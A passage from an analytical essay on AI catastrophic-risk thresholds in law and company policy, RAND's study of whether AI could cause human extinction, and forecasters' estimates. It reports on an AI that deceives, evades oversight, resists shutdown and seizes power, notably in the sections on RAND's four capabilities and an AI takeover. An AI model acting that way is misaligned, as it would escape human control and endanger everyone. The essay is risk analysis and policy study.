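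The thresholds for economic damage aren't proportional to those for deaths or casualties. SB 53 pairs $1 billion in damage with 50 casualties, or $20 million per casualty. OpenAI's figures come to roughly $100 million per casualty, and Bostrom and Ćirković's to $1 million per death. Such different ratios suggest that the people who set these thresholds chose round numbers without trying to work out how much economic damage is as bad as a death.

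A claim about catastrophic risk is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the smallest loss it counts as catastrophic. A developer that reports to California that it found no catastrophic risk has ruled out far more than a researcher who expects no global catastrophe. A reader who knows the term from the research literature may wrongly think that SB 53 covers only disasters on the scale of a world war.

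### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's policy comes closest to dividing catastrophes by size. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, a model reached CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 was for help to stronger attackers, such as a team of experts with moderate resources, and for weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

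In that version, CB-2 differed from CB-1 in the novelty of the weapon, the expected damage and the kind of attacker. For a rough sense of the scale implied by the comparison with COVID-19, the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Ten times that would be 150 million deaths, well above Bostrom and Ćirković's line but less than 2% of humanity.

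Anthropic has changed the threshold more than once. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), in March 2025 the company introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources, which described the attacker rather than the size of the loss. Version 3.3, of May 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", so the wording in version 3.0 may not match the current wording. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the predecessor of the lower threshold.

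OpenAI makes a similar division in its framework. In its middle tier for biological and chemical risks, a model gives meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats. In the top tier, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI gives no number of deaths for either tier.

A weapon's novelty is a poor measure of the damage it could do. A new weapon might hardly spread, while a known one could kill a great many people in a crowded city. Novelty matters mainly because vaccines, treatments and detection methods may not exist yet, which makes very large losses more likely, though not certain. None of these thresholds distinguishes between damage that humanity could recover from and damage that it could not.

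### Does anyone have a level above catastrophic?

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act defines existential risk separately from global catastrophic risk, but it places no duties on AI developers. The state laws that do regulate developers have only one level of severity.

The tiers in company policies rank what a model can do, not how much people could lose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. In the cyber domain, as Jackson and colleagues quote them, a High model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The policy applies the same minimum of "severe harm" to both levels.

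Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, as did the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in 2023. Under this definition, nobody has to prove that a loss would be permanent before a safeguard applies, but a company can meet its obligations on "catastrophic risk" without considering the worst cases separately.

Outsiders sometimes assess existential safety separately from current harms. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, gave AI companies a separate grade for "existential safety", meaning how prepared they were for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Grey and Segerie report that no company scored above a D in this category.

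A developer could create an existential tier without a new law. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and it allows "multiple-tiered thresholds". New York and Illinois use the same words.

### Why companies set thresholds on capabilities

Chin separates a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from an event and its consequence, and compares this approach with hazard analysis in safety engineering. In a biological attack, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological abilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. State laws define the consequence, whereas companies mostly set their thresholds on the hazard.

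A company has to choose a model's safeguards before releasing it. Tests can show whether the model helps a novice with a difficult task, but not who will use it next year or how many people an attack would kill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which a model that exceeds a certain level of capability must have stricter safeguards. A company can apply such a rule as soon as it has the test results, whereas a rule that applied only once a model would kill 1,000 people would be much harder to use because the company would have to predict the deaths.

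OpenAI notes that some capability tests can rule out that a model has reached a new level of capability, but that a high score doesn't prove it has. The company then looks at further evidence, such as trials by human experts, and makes an overall judgement. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached the new level simply because it could not rule this out.

Much is lost in translating deaths into capabilities. Suppose that attackers make A attempts a year, that a model raises the chance of success from q₀ to q₁, and that each successful attack kills D people. The extra expected deaths per year are then

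A × (q₁ − q₀) × D.

A capability test gives some information about how much a model raises an attack's chance of success (q₁ − q₀), but almost none about the number of attempts a year (A) and often little about the deaths per successful attack (D). Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. That adds 0.2 successful attacks a year, which means 200 extra expected deaths a year if each successful attack kills 1,000 people, or 200,000 if each kills a million. The model could receive the same capability rating in both cases.

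In a related criticism, Jackson and colleagues find that many cyber thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. Meta is an exception because it bases its cyber thresholds on outcomes such as large-scale fraud or automated attacks on well-defended networks. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul wanted thresholds for when risks would be severe without safeguards, but Jackson and colleagues note that no authoritative set exists.

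They propose using Bayesian networks to connect capabilities with harm. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, in which the probability of each one depends on those that feed into it. A network for phishing, their case study, could link the model's writing ability, the number of attackers, the strength of email filters and the resulting losses. New evidence about any one of these would change the estimates for the others. This should work best for crimes that happen every day. A civilisation-ending attack has no past cases to supply the probabilities, so experts would have to guess most of them.

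### The case for a separate existential level

Ordinary law deters harm partly by making those responsible pay for it, and insurance spreads the cost. Neither works for extinction, because no one would be left to receive compensation, order it or pay it. The new state laws don't solve this problem. New York's penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, punish failures such as not reporting an incident and are not meant to cover the damage itself.

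The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution. When an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, but that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Developers would then pay for near misses, but the damages become absurdly large when the risk is extinction. Suppose an activity has a 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a smaller accident that reaches court. At $10 million per life, the expected cost of the extinction risk is $82 billion. Because the court has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of hearing a case, it would have to award 1,000 times that amount, or $82 trillion, which is a large part of the world's annual output.

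However, the argument from liability supports a level for uninsurable losses, which would begin long before extinction. Nobody could pay for the deaths of 820 million people, and far smaller disasters would bankrupt any company. The United States has limited the liability of nuclear operators since 1957 because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents.

Another argument is about how likely a disaster can be before society refuses to accept the risk. If a government tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an activity kills 1,000 people, it accepts one expected death per year. By the same standard, it could tolerate at most a 1 in 8.2 billion chance each year of a disaster that kills all 8.2 billion people. A disaster that unlikely would happen on average once every 8.2 billion years, which is almost twice the age of the Earth.

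Safety regulators already set a lower tolerable probability for larger possible losses. British guidance for major industrial hazards treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. Under the traditional Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely, whereas expected deaths alone would require it to be only ten times less likely. If we start again from a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, the Dutch rule would reduce the tolerable chance of extinction to about 1 in 67 quadrillion per year.

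Both rules give a smooth curve, though, so a regulator could read off the tolerable probability for 8.2 billion deaths just as it does for 8,000, without needing a special level for the largest losses. A separate level is justified only if permanent losses differ in kind from other losses. For those who give weight to future generations, the obvious candidate for that difference is the loss of everything that would have come later.

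Grey and Segerie give another reason, which doesn't depend on how much future people matter. Societies usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, and no one can learn from an existential catastrophe. The state laws rely heavily on this kind of learning. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and each state will publish regular summaries of the reports. These rules may prevent a second cyberattack, but they help against an existential attack only if smaller incidents give warning first.

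The death-based thresholds can also miss some existential losses, and raising the casualty figure wouldn't fix this. If people permanently lost control of their future without casualties, the event would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk unless it also involved more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A takeover would probably involve theft or destruction on that scale, but the definition would then apply because of the property, not the loss of control.

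### The case against it

No one can measure whether an activity has a 1 in 8.2 billion chance of ending humanity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible in its effects. A threshold that a company can't test may become a formality, since an optimistic enough assessor can pass any model.

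Very small estimates are also unreliable because the calculation itself may be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in a 2010 paper on improbable disasters. Suppose a calculation puts the yearly chance of extinction at 1 in 8.2 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If the chance of extinction would then be 1 in 100,000, the possibility of error alone contributes 1 in 100 million, which is 82 times the tolerated level. More careful arithmetic within the same model would not reduce that contribution.

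This objection is stronger against a precise numerical limit than against a separate level. Companies already use thresholds they struggle to measure. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. In response, it kept the threshold and committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. A developer could likewise explain why it believes an attack would be recoverable, and let outside experts challenge its reasons.

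Critics can also point out that the same safeguards protect against losses of every size, so a new level would only add paperwork if it led to nothing more than those safeguards. Anthropic's plans for its stricter deployment standard included controls on who may use a model, filters that check requests and answers in real time, later monitoring for suspicious activity, and a rapid response when users find ways around the rules. A filter that blocks help with a biological weapon may prevent an attack on one building or a global pandemic. The company may not know which, because the attacker's first questions might look the same in both cases.

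But a safeguard that is good enough for one loss may be inadequate for another. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a model, each with a 1% chance of success if nothing stops it, and a filter blocks 99.9% of them at random. One attack would then succeed every hundred years on average. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, the expected loss would be 10 deaths a year, far fewer than many ordinary technologies cause. If a successful attack killed everyone, the same filter would leave a chance of extinction of about 1% a year and 63% over a century, which no sensible government would accept.

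A separate level would therefore matter most when a company or government decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI's legal framework already includes this step, and the company does not deploy a model if that risk is too high unless it can reduce it further. The acceptable risk could be much lower for attacks from which humanity might not recover. This would need a reasoned judgement about recovery, stated separately from expected deaths, but not a new casualty threshold in law. The existing thresholds would be enough for attacks that have no plausible route to a permanent loss.

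## Could an AI-enabled attack kill everyone?

Extinction is the only existential loss we can identify without forecasting whether humanity would recover. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that it would be immensely difficult for an AI to kill everyone, but they couldn't rule it out.

### The hypothesis RAND tried to refute

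As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team expected this to be true but tried to prove it wrong, which would have taken only one convincing scenario.

Vermeer and his two co-authors chose three dangers that people often call existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. For each one, they worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone and what obstacles it would face. They studied whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction. They gave no probability. Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0% and 10%, and that his team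 doubted whether such numbers help anyone make policy.

The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because a scenario that might end in extinction doesn't refute it. A study could find serious danger without refuting the hypothesis, and this is roughly what happened. RAND dismissed nuclear war as a means of extinction, could not decide whether pathogens could kill everyone, and found that deliberate heating of the planet could, although it was unclear what AI would add.

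### The arithmetic of survivors

A disaster could kill almost everyone and still leave many survivors. Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of humanity, which would leave 820,000 people alive from a world population of 8.2 billion. He thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. That is close to the population of 5,000 that some forecasters use as a proxy for extinction.

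| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Roughly the population of |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million | Germany |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | New York City |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | Guyana |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | Andorra |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | Tuvalu |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 | A large village |

Going from 820,000 survivors to 5,000 means killing another 815,000 people, only 0.01% of the original population. But these people would be the hardest to kill, since many of them would have survived because they were hard to reach. They might live on remote islands, at polar research stations, or in places that closed their borders in time.

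For a disease, the number of survivors is

N × (1 − c × f)

where N is the population, c is the share of people the disease reaches, and f is the share of those people it kills. Both shares have to be almost 100%. A disease that killed everyone it infected, but never reached one person in 10,000, would also leave 820,000 people. To get below 5,000, it could miss no more than about one person in 1.6 million.

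Isolation also gives humanity many separate chances to survive. Suppose 100 isolated communities each have a 5% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that all of them die is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If they all depend on the same thing, so that they survive or die together, that chance is 95%. A threat that has to reach each community separately is therefore much less likely to cause extinction than one that changes the conditions everybody lives in.

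There is good historical evidence that isolation works. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and the territory had no deaths from the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship dock, about a fifth of the population died.

An attack could lead to extinction without killing everyone directly. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, requires only that a catastrophe kill virtually everyone and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children. In a report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND concedes that even a viable group of survivors could face a high risk of extinction, because so small a population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

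### Why nuclear war probably falls short

RAND considered three ways in which AI could lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive leaders with false messages or false technical data, or it could gain unauthorised control of nuclear weapons. RAND did not dismiss these possibilities, but judged that the weapons would not cause extinction even if an AI launched all of them.

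The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that these are too few to hit everyone directly, since people live in so many places, and too few to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The ash comparison is the least reassuring, because that impact wiped out about three-quarters of all species, and a much smaller disaster could still be terrible for humans.

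Nuclear winter, a period of cold and darkness caused by smoke from burning cities, would endanger most people outside the target areas. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and block sunlight over the whole planet, so harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

The most recent official US assessment is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress ordered. The committee described four plausible wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that countries would hold about half of their stockpiles in reserve. RAND's scenario, in which every warhead is launched, involves about six times as many warheads as the committee's largest war. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield weapons, far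 more than countries have today.

The committee did not calculate how cold the world would become or how many people would die, so its report can't confirm RAND's conclusion. Nor does it test the claim about contaminated farmland, because Congress had left radioactive fallout out of the committee's remit. The report mainly explains why estimates differ so much. Each step adds uncertainty, from the number of weapons and the amount of material that burns to the height of the smoke and the response of crops, markets and governments. The National Academies conclude that climate models are fairly good, but that scientists know much less about the fires and about how people would respond.

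The main scientific dispute is over how high the smoke would rise. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much would reach it. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the US nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their judgement, because a severe nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even for the side that won. Even if they do, that doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

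RAND's conclusion seems to hold even under pessimistic estimates of nuclear winter. Ross cites research in which a war between the United States and Russia cools the Earth at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. Humans survived that ice age with stone tools, but they had thousands of years to adapt, and the cold after a nuclear war would come within weeks. *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, energyskeptic's blog summary of the Academies' report, cites other researchers' estimates that the resulting famine would kill one to five billion people. The upper figure matches a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, which estimated that a US–Russian war could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger.

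Five billion deaths would leave about 3.2 billion people, 640,000 times the 5,000 used as a proxy for extinction. The survivors would include many of those with the best access to food. All of the Academies' scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere, and a study by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that several island countries, including Australia and New Zealand, could probably still feed their populations in a nuclear winter. A famine also eases as people die, because the remaining food has to feed fewer people. The nuclear war in the false-alarm case would be the worst catastrophe in human history, but extinction would require some further cause.

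### Why pathogens come closer

RAND treated pathogens as more dangerous than nuclear weapons mainly because infected people can carry a disease to places the attacker never reached. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, its authors could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but could not rule it out. Vermeer goes a little further in his article, where he calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat and writes that people or machines could probably design pathogens with a combined lethality of nearly 100%. This is a judgement about what may become possible, and no disease known in humans has come close to killing everyone.

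Animal diseases show that a population can recover from a small fraction of survivors. In 1950 Australian authorities released a virus to control wild rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. The rabbit population fell sharply, but some animals never caught the disease and others resisted it. Within a few years the survivors' descendants were more resistant, the virus had become milder, and rabbit numbers were rising again.

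Disease can destroy a species. Biologists believe that a fungal infection has contributed to the extinction of about 90 amphibian species since the mid-twentieth century. Many of these species lived only in small areas, so they had few separate populations that could escape. Humans, by contrast, live on every continent and can recognise an epidemic, close borders and develop treatments.

RAND therefore saw isolated communities as the main obstacle. Faced with a disease that threatened the whole species, some people would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to find another way to kill them. It would have to do so while the pandemic was killing the workers who run power stations and data centres. RAND thought the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

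The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns on threats to humanity, published a reply a month later, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. RAND had argued that an AI would need either human helpers or robots that can do many kinds of physical work. The Observatory answered that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire or persuade people. The second point is more convincing for the start of an attack than for its end. People might unknowingly do small jobs for the attack, but few would go on helping once they saw that the aim was to kill every human, including themselves.

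### Why heating the planet could be enough

RAND did not think that AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to cooler places, if necessary to the poles. Research on heat stress supports this. When air is so hot and humid that sweat no longer cools the body, even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that such conditions would begin in some regions if the world warmed by about 7°C. With 11–12°C of warming, they would affect the places where most people live today, but not much of the far north and south.

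To make the whole planet uninhabitable, an attacker would need a greenhouse gas far more potent than carbon dioxide. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that industry can make such gases in large quantities and that they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, which is less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave humans nowhere on Earth to live.

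In this scenario, nobody would have to find the isolated survivors, because the air would become too hot even on remote islands. This is the case in which all the communities survive or die together, so the chance of extinction is 95% instead of 0.6%. Some people might hold out in sealed, cooled shelters, but they would have to grow food and maintain their equipment there for centuries.

RAND's researchers accepted that heating was a "true extinction threat" and might refute their hypothesis. According to The Sociable, they hesitated only because it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental". The physical danger doesn't depend on AI, since people could in theory build the factories themselves. An AI might help coordinate the work and hide its purpose, but the report did not show that this help would be decisive.

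Hiding it would be very hard. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of a banned ozone-depleting gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although no country had reported making it. They noticed the rise in air samples from remote monitoring stations, and other scientists later traced much of it to eastern China. An attacker who spread 300 million tonnes over 20 years would release more than a thousand times that increase each year. The factories would also need enormous supplies of energy and raw materials, and thousands of workers or machines.

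RAND assessed the three dangers separately, but thought a capable attacker might combine them, so that no single one had to kill almost everyone. If two disasters each killed 99.9% of the people alive when they struck, and the second killed survivors of the first at random, only 8,200 people would be left. The number would probably be higher, because the same isolation could protect people from both. Combining methods makes extinction more plausible, but not by as much as multiplying the death rates suggests.

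### The four capabilities

RAND used the three scenarios to identify four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would need to have that as an objective. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep working without humans to maintain it, because it would still need to kill the last survivors after society had collapsed. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing.

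Even so, Vermeer writes that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, and that developers have already observed systems capable of scheming and deception. The four capabilities are also linked, because an AI good enough at planning and deception to get control of chemical plants would probably be better than today's systems at keeping itself running too.

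It is unclear whether extinction requires an actor that intends it. RAND found that none of its scenarios could cause extinction by accident. *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026), an essay from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, raises the possibility that AI systems outside human control cause pollution and war on an unprecedented scale, and that humanity dies out as a result. Humans have destroyed many species without intending to, usually by hunting them or taking over their land. An AI that controlled much of the world's industry could similarly make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal. But it would already need great power, and people would have to be unable to stop it when they saw the damage. RAND's claim is therefore more secure if humans are still in charge.

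The AI may not need to survive without human maintainers in every scenario either. This ability is essential in a pandemic, because the AI has to deal with the isolated communities afterwards. It seems less important for heating, because the gases would go on warming the planet after the last computer had failed. The Sociable reports that the minimum requirements for that scenario are only large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment, and the objective of extinction.

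The list describes an AI that attacks on its own. Human attackers using AI would supply some of these capabilities themselves, so the AI would need fewer of them.

### Would there be time to respond?

RAND also found that extinction threats of this kind would probably unfold slowly enough for people to respond. This is most plausible for the final stage. A nuclear exchange could be over within hours, but the famine would last for years, giving governments time to ration food and plant hardier crops. A new disease could reach most countries within about three months, as COVID-19 did in early 2020, but it would take much longer to reach every isolated community.

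Heating is the slowest of the three, because the factories would take years to build and the oceans would delay some of the warming. But the gases would stay in the air for centuries, and nobody has a practical way to remove them on that scale. People might be able to offset some of the heat by reflecting sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree this way, but countering an extinction-level amount of warming would take a far larger effort, which people would have to keep up for as long as the gases lasted. To be useful, a response would therefore have to come before the factories had released most of the gas.

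Vermeer's recommendations in Scientific American follow from this. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, and better surveillance for pandemics, all of which would help whether or not AI was involved. He also supports AI safety research, but not a halt to AI development, because people care about its benefits and the risk of extinction is highly uncertain. The Existential Risk Observatory regards this as an irresponsible "wait and see" approach.

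### What if an AI had already taken control?

The Observatory mainly objects that RAND imagined the wrong order of events. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that people who seize power seldom begin by killing all their subjects. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. An AI could do the same, perhaps using propaganda and hired people, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if that were its goal.

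The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The attack killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, or about 0.01%, and the country surrendered. The same proportion of the world's population today would be about a million people, while extinction would require 8.2 billion deaths.

The example proves less than the Observatory thinks. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died in the days of fighting around the bombing, and a large German army was already in the country. More importantly, the occupation lasted only five years, because countries Germany had not conquered kept fighting and eventually liberated the Netherlands. An AI that wanted unlimited time would therefore have to control the whole world permanently.

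If the AI managed this, it could shrink the population slowly without killing anyone. If it kept births so low that each generation was half the size of the one before, the population would fall below 5,000 after 21 generations, or about 630 years. The AI would not need a disease with near-total lethality, and it would have centuries to deal with the isolated communities. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, another essay in the same collection, also treats gradual disempowerment as a route to extinction, alongside a sudden attack by a rogue AI. Its author thinks such an outcome could be more likely than not, but offers this as a personal view.

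A commenter on the Observatory's post complained that it "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone. The complaint is fair as regards RAND's physical findings, because the post does not show that nuclear war would kill the last few million people or that a pandemic would reach every island. But the post does weaken RAND's reassurance that a slow threat would give people time to respond, since they could respond only if they still had the power to do so. An AI that was already in control would not need to hide its actions, and it could keep human workers alive to maintain its machines until it had replacements.

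The hard step is then the takeover itself, which RAND did not study and the Observatory largely assumes. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble what people fear. Several of these abilities overlap with RAND's four. The main differences are that a takeover doesn't require the AI to aim for extinction or to do without human labour.

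The Observatory's sequence is at least as important as RAND's for deciding whether an attack is existential. Under the broad definition, a permanent takeover would be an existential loss even if nearly everyone was still alive. If the AI killed everyone 600 years later, the loss would be much worse, but the takeover would already have made the attack existential.

### Weapons that nobody has thought of

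The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. The researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves, and its best method might be one that no human has imagined. Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but his team did not analyse that possibility.

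The history of nuclear weapons supports this objection. A careful study in 1930 of the deadliest weapons would have covered poison gas, bomber aircraft and disease. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb less than seven years later. Even if researchers had proved that no weapon known in 1930 could cause extinction, they would not have shown that this was true of the weapons of 1960.

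Some of RAND's reasoning would still apply to an unknown weapon. To kill everyone, the weapon would have to reach every isolated community or ruin something that all of them depend on. An AI would also need some way of acting in the physical world to build and use it. One commenter on the Observatory's post argued that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The post doesn't give one. This isn't a decisive weakness, since the post's claim is that humans may be unable to think of such a strategy, but it makes the claim almost impossible to test. Unknown weapons can only add to the chance of extinction from the known ones, and nobody can say by how much.

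## How likely is a catastrophe to end in extinction once it has happened?

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, so much more would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct. Forecasters have estimated the chances of both outcomes, and comparing their estimates gives a rough idea of how likely they think such a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

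### Existential losses with and without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and P(C) is its probability. E is any of the three existential outcomes. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three if C happens, so 1 − Q is the probability that at least one follows. The last term covers existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand over so many decisions to machines that they could never take them back.

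Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and, if one happens, an 80% chance of avoiding a permanent loss. The catastrophe then contributes 10% × 20%, or 2%, to the existential risk. If there is also a 1% chance of gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total existential risk is 3%.

The formula follows from the rules of probability and is true whatever the numbers are, so it can't show whether the risk is high or low. Sienicki and Sienicki call it an accounting identity and don't estimate any of its terms.

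They also point out that a safeguard can make recovery from a catastrophe less likely on average while reducing the total risk. Suppose the 10% consists of an 8% chance of a catastrophe from which humanity always recovers and a 2% chance of one from which it never does. A safeguard cuts the first to 2% and the second to 1.5%. The existential risk falls from 2% to 1.5%. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe also falls, from 80% to 57%, because most of the prevented catastrophes were recoverable.

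### The tournament of 2022

The best-known forecasts of both catastrophe and extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts predate the recent advances in AI.

According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with the Institute, 169 forecasters took part. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The rest were experts, including about 30 AI experts. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and revised them over four stages.

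Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For questions about years after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and they were scored on how accurate these predictions were. The Institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

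The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for AI, and its last column shows the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure.

| Forecasters | By year | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
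| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the two groups' ratios for 2100 are fairly close, so they seem to have disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would end in extinction. Both ratios also rise with time. Perhaps forecasters expected later AI systems to be more capable, which would make a catastrophe in the 2080s harder to survive than one in the 2020s.

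### AI compared with bombs and disease

The same calculation for other dangers gives much lower ratios, except for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. All the forecasts in this table are superforecasters' medians for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
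| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. (The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because some of the Institute's funders worried that discussing the subject could spread dangerous information.)

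For catastrophes of every kind, the superforecasters' median estimates were about 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, so the extinction estimate was 11% of the catastrophe estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' medians as 20% and 6%, a ratio of 30%.

None of these ratios is a forecast that anyone actually made. The person with the median forecast for catastrophe may not be the one with the median forecast for extinction, and dividing one by the other can give a misleading result. Imagine three forecasters:

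| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Second | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Third | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |

Dividing the median forecast for extinction (0.5%) by the median forecast for catastrophe (2%) gives 25%, but the median of the three people's own ratios is only 5%. The 18% and 25% figures for AI could be too high or too low for the same reason.

They also cover only part of 1 − Q, because the tournament's extinction question excluded irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. An AI catastrophe should therefore be more likely to be existential in the broad sense than to end in extinction.

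### Why an AI catastrophe might be harder to survive

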